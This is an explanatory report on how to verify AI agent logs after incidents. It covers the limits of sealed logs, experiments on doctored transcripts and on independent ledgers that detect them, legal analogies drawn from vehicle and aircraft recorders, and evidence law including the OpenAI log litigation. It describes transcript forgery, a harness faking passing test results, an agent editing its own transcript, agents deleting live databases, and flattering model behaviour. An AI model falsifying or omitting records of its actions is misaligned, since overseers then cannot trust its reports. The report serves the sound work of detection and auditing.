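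The evidence supports the claim if it shows that the records captured every email in scope and that every email complied. The records contradict the claim if they establish even one violation. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three records agree, and a person approved this recipient and attachment before sending | Met the policy |
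| tx-23 | The gateway delivered it; the agent's log has a click on "confirm"; the complete approval log has no approval | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log cites no approval, and a storage migration destroyed that hour of the approval log | Undecidable |
| An unlogged email | The gateway lists four emails from the agent's account; the agent's signed log verifies but lists three | Undecidable |

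The violation in tx-23 contradicts the claim about March, whatever the other emails turn out to be. The agent's log passed every integrity check but may still be incomplete, because it lacks a fourth email that only the gateway revealed. The auditor cannot say who sent that email, because a person might have used the same account. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each message.

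### Why a sealed log cannot prove it is complete

Zhao proves that this limit does not depend on the quality of the seal. The proof generously assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents one.

Suppose a log lists two emails, a and b, both with valid approvals. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent an email c without approval that the log omits. The log is the same in both cases, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if c exists, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it does not. A rule that never gives a wrong answer can therefore only return "undecidable".

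Adding a signature, a hash chain and a checkpoint held by an outsider does not make it possible to distinguish the two histories. All three are computed from the entries that the audited party submitted. Those entries are a and b in both histories, so the signatures, hash chains and checkpoints are identical too.

The result applies whenever an extra violation could have occurred without changing the independent records. A mail gateway removes the ambiguity if c had to pass through it, because the gateway's log would contain c in only one of the two histories. The ambiguity remains if the agent had another way to send email. Zhao's conditions are only necessary, so meeting them does not establish that a claim is true.

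Refuting a claim takes much less evidence. One authenticated email and an approval log that is complete for the relevant period are enough to contradict the March claim, even if half of the other records are missing. The approval log has to be complete because the violation is a missing approval. The email should also appear in a record that the audited party does not write. Zhao's assumption that logs never contain invented actions is reasonable for a company with something to hide, but an intruder could plant a false entry, and Dai and colleagues' altered harness added one.

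In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a related point about testing agents for safety. An analyst looking for cases where a coding agent deleted a database may need only a few confirmed ones. Such cases are rare enough to check by hand, so the analyst should worry mainly about missing some.

Incident reports tend to mix claims that are easy to prove with claims that are hard to prove. A single line in the retailer's gateway log can show that the agent deleted the live database. But "the agent deleted nothing else" and "no customer data left our systems" are claims about every action the agent took. The developer's own sealed log doesn't support them, because sealing a log doesn't show that every action was recorded in it.

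### Whether careful readers notice

Dai and colleagues measured how often close reading exposes a doctored transcript. Five harnesses attempted 14 programming tasks twice each, for 140 runs. The researchers copied 115 of the records and changed each copy in one place, by removing, rewriting or adding a passage. They refined the changes until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one.

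Three language models and a panel of 20 people then read the originals and the altered copies one at a time, without being told which were which. Three of the people judged each record, and the majority decided the panel's answer.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
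| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

If one record in ten were altered, fewer than a fifth of the records Gemini flagged would be altered, despite its 85% score. About half of the records Claude flagged would be altered, but Claude would miss half of the alterations.

All four readers noticed added passages most often. DeepSeek caught 80% of them, but only 22% of the removed ones. The researchers also asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the false aider records were faithful accounts. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek suspected the honest records more often than the incomplete ones. When asked about faithfulness, Claude flagged the invented paragraph about passing tests in all 14 records. When asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

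The models otherwise read the record well, correctly naming the software fault that the agent was addressing in 74% to 91% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 17% or less when they had only the finished code. A transcript can therefore be extremely useful to an investigator who cannot check it. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that were supported by something other than the agent's own words. Better models will presumably catch clumsier forgeries, but a missing passage may leave nothing to find if the text around it reads smoothly.

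### Matching two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second account of the run, called a ledger. A separate process writes it at the two places a harness cannot avoid. The process records every request and reply between the harness and the model, and every program that starts and every file that changes on the machine where the agent works.

A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record, entry by entry. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and one found only in the record was invented or rewritten. The comparison has to run in both directions, because an auditor who only confirmed that every entry in the record had a counterpart in the ledger would not notice entries the harness had dropped.

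The comparison needs a list of exemptions because harnesses legitimately add some text, but those exemptions can make the results look better than they are. In an early test on 115 altered records and their originals, the script caught 109 of the alterations. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. After the researchers saw the records and added more exemptions, it flagged one original.

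They therefore ran a stricter test with every rule fixed in advance, using 84 new runs of three harnesses under a different model, GPT-5.5. The script caught 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or rewritten text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Every record triggered findings when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a different task, so the rules were not simply lax. One of the two misses was a test result changed from "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so it never passed through the point where the ledger recorded data.

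The check for omissions reported gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, and the gaps were real. All 15 came from SWE-agent, the harness that drops tool calls it rejects. Of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 made through it, 37 were missing from the saved records. Most of these were sent several at a time or used a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. SWE-agent reported the rejections to the model, so the model received information that is missing from the transcript.

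The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip fabrications past the script. The script caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the run, because it checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times. After a one-line repair between the first and second rounds, the script caught all 50 attempts in the second.

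### When one company runs everything

The researchers kept the ledger themselves in these experiments, so it was only as independent as they were, and they assumed that whoever ran the machine was honest. To test that assumption, they asked the model's provider for its stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. If someone running the harness had rewritten the ledger, comparing it with the provider's copies would have revealed the change.

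In the retailer's case the developer is also the provider, so the company under suspicion would also own any ledger and the provider's copies. Dai and colleagues describe a ledger with no outside copy as a consistency check under the operator's control.

Comparing the company's two logs would still catch a fault like SWE-agent's, or an agent that had edited its own transcript. If the company also sent out frequent checkpoints of both logs, a forger would have to alter both consistently before the next checkpoint. But the comparison cannot persuade an outsider who suspects the company itself of lying. Zhao's model counts a mail gateway run by another team in the same company as an independent writer. This makes sense if the suspect is the team that runs the agent, but much less in a lawsuit against the company.

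Even a provider with no stake in the outcome could hold a false record, because a harness can falsify what the model receives as well as what the auditor sees. Dai and colleagues built a harness that replaced a failing test result with a passing one before either the model or the transcript received it. The false result therefore also appeared in the record of model traffic, and it would have been in the provider's copies. The ledger, however, had recorded the real exit codes, which are numbers that programs return to the operating system to signal success or failure. These codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

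When one company owns the model, the harness and the machine, it also controls the exit codes. The only records outside its control are those of actions that reached someone else's systems, such as the retailer's gateway log and the host log. An email leaves a record with the recipient's mail provider, and an attack leaves traces on the victim's servers, as the July 2026 intrusion did at Hugging Face. Each of these records covers only the part of the run that reached its owner's systems.

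*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes making such records systematic. Every service that an agent calls would sign a receipt with hashes of the request and the reply, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and post it to a public log. The agent's operator could not forge a receipt without the service's key. In Figuera's prototype, a receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte and about half a millisecond of computing time. But services have no particular reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

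The scheme also assumes that at least one service is honest, and it does not by itself show whether the operator has returned every receipt. If the public log holds twenty receipts for an agent and its operator returns ten, all ten will pass every check. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having services post each receipt to several logs. When a developer runs an agent for its own purposes, such as a safety test, it is both owner and operator, and it holds the only key that opens the receipts. An investigator would then have to get the key from the developer or request records from each service.

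### Actions that leave no trace outside

Suppose the retailer's gateway shows that the agent read the customer list at 10:03, a minute before it deleted the database. The retailer asks whether the agent kept a copy, and the developer says no. Saving a copy on the developer's own servers would not have involved anyone else's system, so the outside records would be the same whether or not a copy existed. By Zhao's proof, those records cannot support the developer's answer, and they cannot contradict it either.

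The absence of outside records does not show that nothing happened. Figuera points out that an owner who finds no receipts cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted without calling any participating service. Shaw quotes a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, which states more generally that checking records cannot establish whether every action that mattered left a record.

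Other evidence can partly show that nothing was left out. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a closed network whose only exit was the program that wrote the ledger, and no connection by any other route succeeded. This design rules out unrecorded connections that bypassed the ledger program. To rely on the same kind of evidence for a developer's own servers, an outsider would need to have inspected the setup before the incident or to control the exit. Even then, the evidence would cover only attempts to send something out of the network. If a copy of the customer list stayed on an internal disk, someone would have to search the disk to find it.

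If nobody made those arrangements in time, the investigator can report that the agent read the list and deleted the database, but that there is not enough evidence to tell whether it kept a copy. Zhao asks who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty, and whether a gap in the record should ever count as a violation, but leaves both questions open.

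## Event data recorders in cars and aircraft, and what an AI system would have to record

Regulators of cars and aircraft deal with part of this problem before any accident by prescribing what a machine must record. A company decides what an ordinary log contains, how long to keep it and who may read it, whereas a public rule sets what a crash recorder must contain and which event triggers saving. The rule also requires that the data survive the crash and be protected from overwriting, and outsiders can buy a device that reads them.

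The manufacturer still designs the crash recorder and its software, so the recorder's data are not independent of the manufacturer. But the manufacturer does that work before anyone knows which car will crash, and after the crash the recorder is in somebody else's car, whereas an AI developer's log usually stays on the developer's own servers.

### The American rule for cars

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of data around a crash. The American standard is Part 563 of the federal transport regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces in full. It covers passenger cars and other light vehicles that have a recorder, but does not require manufacturers to fit one.

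Under the rule, the EDR captures readings in temporary memory as the car drives, continually overwriting them. It records them to permanent memory when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or when an airbag or similar single-use restraint deploys. This trigger suits collisions between vehicles better than collisions with people. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two move on together, the impact slows the car by only about 2.4 km/h, so a fatal collision could leave no EDR record.

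Every EDR must store 15 items. They include the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on before the crash, and the change in velocity during it, sampled 100 times a second. Others cover the driver's seat belt and the timing of the front airbags. The last item records whether the EDR saved the complete file, so an investigator can recognise a recording that was cut short. The rule requires steering angle only if the manufacturer already chooses to record it, and its definition of EDR data excludes audio and video.

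For years the US rule on event data recorders in cars required five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. A car at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres between readings. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or roughly 200 readings of speed instead of 10. Its research had found that five seconds was often too short for crashes at intersections or where a car left the road. Two readings a second could also miss a driver briefly pressing the wrong pedal.

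NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) then delayed the change. The longer recording becomes mandatory for a quarter of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles from 1 September 2028, half from 2029, three-quarters from 2030 and all of them from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033. A car built in 2030 could therefore still legally record only five seconds.

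The upgrade costs an estimated $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. Manufacturers said they needed time to add memory and reserve power, because the recorder must save all 20 seconds even if the crash cuts off the car's electricity. They also warned they might switch recorders off in some models to avoid breaking the rule. NHTSA took that risk seriously because Part 563 does not apply to a car without a working EDR. A logging standard that applied only to AI developers who chose to keep logs would likewise give them an incentive to stop keeping logs.

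After an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the data so that no later event can overwrite them, but data from lesser events have no such protection. In standard crash tests, most of the required data must remain retrievable for at least ten days, although throttle and brake readings are exempt. The manufacturer must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale within 90 days of the model's first sale.

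Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a vehicle's EDR belong to its owner, or to the lessee if it is leased. Others may read the data only under exceptions listed in the Act, such as safety research that does not disclose the owner's identity. An injured owner can therefore have the recorder read without the manufacturer's permission. The Act does not give the owner the same control over a separate crash file that a car uploads to its maker, like the one in dispute after the Key Largo crash.

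Part 563's lock keeps later crashes from overwriting the data, but it doesn't prevent tampering. A group from the engineering association IEEE warned NHTSA that someone with access to a car's diagnostic port could delete the data, and proposed locking the port with encrypted keys. NHTSA declined because the proposal was outside the scope of that rulemaking. Part 563 doesn't require a signature or a hash, so the rule makes the data readable but not tamper-evident.

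### Recording who was driving

An EDR can show that nobody pressed the brake, but in an automated car an investigator also needs to know whether the driver or the software was responsible for braking. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car under certain conditions and prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Each car with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

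The DSSAD writes an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Where appropriate, the entry includes a reason, such as whether the driver pressed the off switch or took hold of the wheel. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version that was running at the time.

Suppose the system asks the driver to take over at 12:59:40, the driver turns the wheel at 12:59:48 and the car hits a barrier a second later. The DSSAD would record all three events. The regulation allows each timestamp to be wrong by up to a second, so the driver might have had control for much less than a second or for almost three. If two entries share a timestamp, the record must still show which came first.

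When the memory is full, the DSSAD deletes its oldest entries first. A footnote to the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use. The data must survive an impact, remain retrievable if the main power fails, and be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port with instructions from the manufacturer. Unlike Part 563, the regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation", including erasure, but leaves the method to the manufacturer.

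China has its own mandatory standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement. NHTSA treats EDRs and DSSADs as distinct systems and says the law behind its 2024 rule did not address data specific to automated driving.

Neither an American EDR nor a Regulation 157 DSSAD has to store what the car's cameras captured or how its perception software interpreted it. If the car failed to brake for a pedestrian, the software may have missed the pedestrian, mistaken them for a shadow, or recognised the danger and responded badly. These failures need different fixes, but the required entries could be identical for all three.

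A newer UN regulation, which countries adopted in June 2026, narrows this gap. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that officials expected it to take effect in January 2027. It covers automated driving systems generally, and according to UN News (2026), it requires vehicles to store safety data and make them available for oversight. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction to the draft that required images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The final requirement may differ, because the drafters amended the recording specifications again before the vote (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

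Images would show whether the pedestrian was visible to the car, but not whether the software recognised a person. To show that, the recorder would have to store the software's list of objects and their estimated positions. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK had proposed wording on "detected objects" in February, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). The list would still come from the manufacturer's software, but investigators could check it against the images.

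### Reading a Tesla without Tesla

Some cars store far more than any rule requires, in formats that only the manufacturer can read. In October 2021 the Netherlands Forensic Institute, the Dutch government's forensic laboratory, announced that it had decoded the driving data stored in Tesla cars. The data included speed, steering angle, pedal positions and the use of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Some of it could go back more than a year, depending on how people used the car.

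The institute said that Tesla had complied with earlier data requests from Dutch investigators, but had supplied only certain signals from a certain period, although the cars held much more. Tesla may have supplied only what it was asked for. Investigators cannot ask for a signal they do not know exists, which is a good reason to publish a list of everything a system records, even if the contents stay confidential.

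Because the institute decoded the data itself, it did not have to rely on the manufacturer's selection. But decoding required a specialist laboratory, and a software update could change the format. It also required the car, and a customer in dispute with an AI developer usually has no device to take apart.

### Aircraft recorders and the people who read them

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores readings from the aircraft's instruments and controls, and a cockpit voice recorder. Both record continuously and overwrite their oldest data, so they can record an accident without detecting it. However, someone has to stop them before they overwrite that recording. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The crew landed safely, but the voice recorder kept running and its two-hour loop erased the sound of the accident.

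The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum recording time on newly built aircraft from 2 hours to 25. This gives an airline about a day to realise that it needs a recording before the recorder overwrites it.

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the UN aviation agency ICAO maintains, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation and arranges to have the flight recorders read. If it lacks a suitable laboratory, it can use another country's. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can send representatives, who may bring engineers from the manufacturer as advisers. The manufacturer can therefore explain an odd reading without controlling the data.

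Annex 13 investigations aim to prevent accidents and do not assign blame. The annex also restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings for other purposes, partly so that crews and witnesses will cooperate. An AI incident body that followed similar rules might learn more than a court would, but an injured customer might not be able to use everything it learned.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka extended the idea to robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They proposed that every robot or autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states. Investigators could then find out what a robot did and why. They also argued that the recorder would need an accident investigation process to go with it.

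A language model's internal state consists of an enormous number of intermediate values for each word it reads or writes, too many to store practically. Someone who has the model's weights and the exact text it received can recompute those values later, at least approximately. Recording the text an AI agent receives therefore serves much of the purpose that recording internal states would serve in a robot.

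### What an AI agent's incident record would contain

Ezell and colleagues group the information that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. In the case of the retailer whose agent deleted a live database, investigators could use each type to answer a different question.

| Information | What it includes | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
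| Activity logs | Standing instructions, user requests, outside content, written reasoning, actions, and the inputs and outputs of each component | Did the words "old test copy" reach the model? |
| System documentation and access | Model and system versions, change logs, sampling settings, and a way to run the same system | Did a recent update introduce the fault? |
| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use | Did the tool list the live database under the wrong name? |

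The logs should cover each component separately. An agent may pass text through filters, other models and programs that extract commands from replies, and any of these can fail while the main model works properly. Even full logs can leave gaps. For example, an agent that uses a web browser may log only snapshots of the screen, which will not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. Users also hold some of the evidence, such as the permissions they granted and the software on their machines.

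Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer should report from what it should keep for investigators. The report would contain a redacted or non-sensitive version of the logs, the exact model and system version, harmless runtime settings and basic facts about the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs and a history of changes to the training data, the harness and other components. For a serious incident, investigators might also need to run the system themselves, on the developer's premises or through a special connection.

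A model's name alone does not show which weights or instructions were in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. The following month xAI's chatbot Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, after someone had altered its standing instructions. An investigator comparing each system's behavior before and after the change would need to know which weights GPT-4o was running and which instructions Grok was following.

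### The exact input, and why a replay can differ

The exact input matters because the harness can change messages before the model receives them. If a conversation gets too long, a harness may shorten or summarise the earlier messages. Suppose the retailer's employee wrote "delete the old test copy of the orders database", and the harness later shortened this to "delete the orders database". The transcript could show the full instruction even though the model acted on the shortened one, and a reader would then blame the model for the harness's mistake.

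Keeping every input in full can take a lot of space because the harness resends the conversation with each call. If a run has 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model receives 5.05 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The developer can instead store each new piece once and keep an ordered list of the pieces in each call. An investigator can still rebuild every input exactly, provided the list also covers anything the harness shortened or dropped.

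The sampling settings matter because a model does not always give the same reply to the same input. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, p(i) is its probability, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose the agent is about to name the database to delete and has only two candidates: the test copy, with a score of 2, and the live database, with a score of 0.

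| Temperature | Chance of naming the live database | Chance of seeing the error at least once in ten replays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 72% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 96% |

If the incident happened at a temperature of 1 and an investigator replayed it at 0.5, all ten replays would probably go well. The investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent does not make this mistake and that the employee must have asked for the live database.

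Recording the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, should make the draws repeatable. In practice they can still differ because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would still have 100 after adding 0.4 to 100 twice, rounding each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101. Servers often process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the model's additions.

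These tiny differences can decide a near tie between two tokens. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the replay may then diverge from the original run. Web pages and databases also change between the incident and the replay, and providers retire old models. A careful investigator feeds the model the saved tool results instead of calling the tools again, which also avoids repeating damage such as deleting a database. But if the harness saved a false result, the replay will repeat it.

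A replay that ends in the deletion shows that the system can produce this error from this input, but one that ends without it does not show that the log is wrong. An investigator with access to the model can instead calculate how probable the recorded reply was at each step. Small rounding differences barely affect these probabilities. A very improbable reply suggests that the recorded input, the reply or the stated model version is wrong. A forger could still pass this check by having the model write the false reply.

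### The trigger and the retention period

An agent's incidents produce no signal like the jolt that triggers an EDR. Deleting a database, paying a bill and emailing a customer list can all look like successful tool calls, and a data theft may go undiscovered for months. An agent's recorder should therefore run continuously, as an aircraft's does, and use a trigger only to select which records to lock and keep for longer.

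Vehicle makers already face a trade-off in choosing that trigger. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises an argument by the industry bodies OICA and CLEPA that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger if a recorder has to store detailed data for several months. Locking every transcript in which an agent deleted a file would similarly preserve many records of harmless work. A narrower list of triggers might cover deletions of live data, payments above a limit, changes to permissions and attempts to get around a block.

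The lock should also cover the whole run, along with the earlier runs that wrote any memories it used, rather than a fixed number of seconds. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, but the cause of an incident can be much older. An agent might read a malicious email on Monday, save its instructions to memory and act on them on Friday.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation is needed. They would also allow longer storage from the start where harm is more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. They don't specify how long the initial period should be. Thirty days would be enough for a deleted database, which the owner notices at once, but not for a leak that takes longer to notice. Six months, which is the period in the UN footnote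 and the EU AI Act's minimum for logs of high-risk systems, would cover more of those leaks but would intrude more on users' privacy.

Someone other than the developer should also be able to trigger the lock. If only the developer's software can do it, records of any incident the software fails to recognise will be deleted on the normal schedule. Users who report a problem to OpenAI can already include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. A developer could treat any such report as a request to preserve the run, and send the user a receipt with the time and a hash of the locked records.

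## Chain of custody and what courts do when records are missing

A locked transcript helps the retailer only if someone can copy it and show, perhaps two years later, that the file presented in court is that copy. Lawyers show this with a chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it.

### What the chain covers

Suppose the agent deleted the retailer's database on a Monday. On Tuesday the retailer's lawyers send the developer a preservation notice, a letter that lists the records they expect to need and asks the developer to stop deleting them. The notice should name the run, the model-call log, the harness log, the software versions and any memories the agent used. A request for "all relevant logs" would let the developer decide which logs are relevant.

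An examiner collecting records from a laptop would make a forensic copy of the whole disk, including the remains of deleted files, using a device that blocks any writing to the original. A cloud service rarely offers a disk to copy, so an engineer at the developer runs a query and exports the result instead. Because the export contains only what the query selected, the examiner should write down the exact query, the account that ran it and the number of entries it returned.

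The examiner then computes a hash of the export and gives it to both sides. From then on, a register lists everyone who opens the file or receives a copy. Analysts work on a duplicate, because even opening a file in the wrong program can alter it. Before the trial, either side can recompute the original's hash and compare it with the one they received.

These protections cover only changes made after 15:00 on Thursday. If an engineer edited the transcript on Wednesday, the hash would match the edited version, and every signature in the register would still be genuine. A checkpoint that an outsider has held since Monday would reveal the edit.

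### Getting a log into evidence in the United States

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar for authenticity. The party offering a record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. The party can do this by describing the system that made the record and showing that it produces accurate results.

Since December 2017, a party has been able to use a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, usually with matching hashes as proof. In the retailer's case, a 902(14) certificate could establish that the lawyers' file is identical to Thursday's export. A 902(13) certificate would have to come from someone who knows how the harness works, probably an employee of the developer.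 That person could sign in good faith without knowing of gaps in what the harness saves.

Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that certification under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. The retailer could therefore accept that the transcript came from the developer's harness and still tell the jury that it is incomplete.

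The committee that Furman chairs has also drafted a Rule 707, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It published a first draft in August 2025, and most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The revised draft covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revision out for comment yet. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version would need more than three years to take effect.

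Even if the rule passes, it probably wouldn't cover most of an agent's log. A gateway entry showing a deletion request, for example, is not the kind of opinion an expert gives. But if the developer used another AI system to read the transcript and conclude that the employee's instruction was ambiguous, the rule might well cover that conclusion. Under the draft note, the judge would consider which records such a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

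A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with evidence that someone has fabricated with generative AI. The party alleging fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support such a finding. If it did, the other side would have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. A customer who suspected that a developer had invented a transcript would struggle with the first step, because the developer holds most of the evidence that could prove the fabrication.

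### When the log no longer exists

In American federal courts, a party must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit. A company must therefore suspend its routine deletion. Losing, altering or destroying evidence in breach of this duty is called spoliation. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since 2015, governs the loss of electronic records.

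Suppose instead that the retailer's lawyers wrote only after the developer had erased the transcript on schedule. The court would first ask whether the developer should have kept it. If the retailer had complained on the day of the incident and threatened to sue, the developer almost certainly should have. If the developer first heard of the incident from the lawyers' letter, it probably broke no duty. The court would then ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to preserve the transcript, and whether another source could replace it. The gateway log could replace the transcript's record of the deletion request, but not its record of the model's reasoning.

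If the record is irreplaceable, the remedy depends on what else the court finds.

| Finding | What the court may do |
|---|---|
| The loss harmed the other party's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss or barring related evidence |
| The party intended to deprive the other side of the record | Presume that the record was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment |

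The harsher measures require intent, so even gross carelessness is not enough. The federal appeals court in New York had allowed juries since *Residential Funding* (2002) to infer from negligence that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, but the 2015 amendment rejected that approach. The drafters reasoned that a carelessly lost record might have helped that party. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a case about missing video from a police officer's Taser, the same court confirmed that a judge or jury must find intent.

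Intent is difficult to prove against a company with a deletion schedule, because the company can attribute the loss to the schedule. Rule 37(e) also applies only to records that once existed. If a harness never saved the model's first reply, no record was lost, so the rule gives a developer no reason to log more.

### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduces its articles. Other publishers later joined the litigation. Much of the evidence is in logs of users' conversations, some of which OpenAI was routinely deleting.

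In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws", and by May it still had not said whether it would set the data aside without an order. *Order* (Wang, 2025), issued more than sixteen months after the lawsuit began, then directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user or a privacy law required deletion.

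Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reported that OpenAI called the preservation order an "unprecedented" privacy violation. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The parties later agreed that OpenAI's duty to keep saving data would end on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

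The publishers and OpenAI also disputed how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing details that identified users. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The rest included people's questions about their finances, relationships and immigration status. OpenAI offered to use search terms to find the relevant conversations.

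Wang rejected the offer. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* explains that she found conversations with no copied text could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Search terms would also have let OpenAI, the party under suspicion, choose which conversations to produce. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, and MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein answered that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and that OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. His reasoning fits ordinary stored conversations better than those OpenAI kept only because a court had barred it from deleting them.

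Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and put off deciding whether to punish it. The publishers renewed their request for sanctions in July. Their brief, News Plaintiffs (2026), alleges that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. It also alleges that a company witness admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI had run searches of the kind it had told the court it could not readily do. When OpenAI first produced the 20 million conversations, they contained 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data "unusable".

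OpenAI disputes this account. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports its argument that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". In Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), the company describes the disputed conduct as routine. The publishers also count tens of billions of compressed logs alongside the deleted ones. Their complaint about the compressed logs is weaker because OpenAI can still decompress a log, at a cost.

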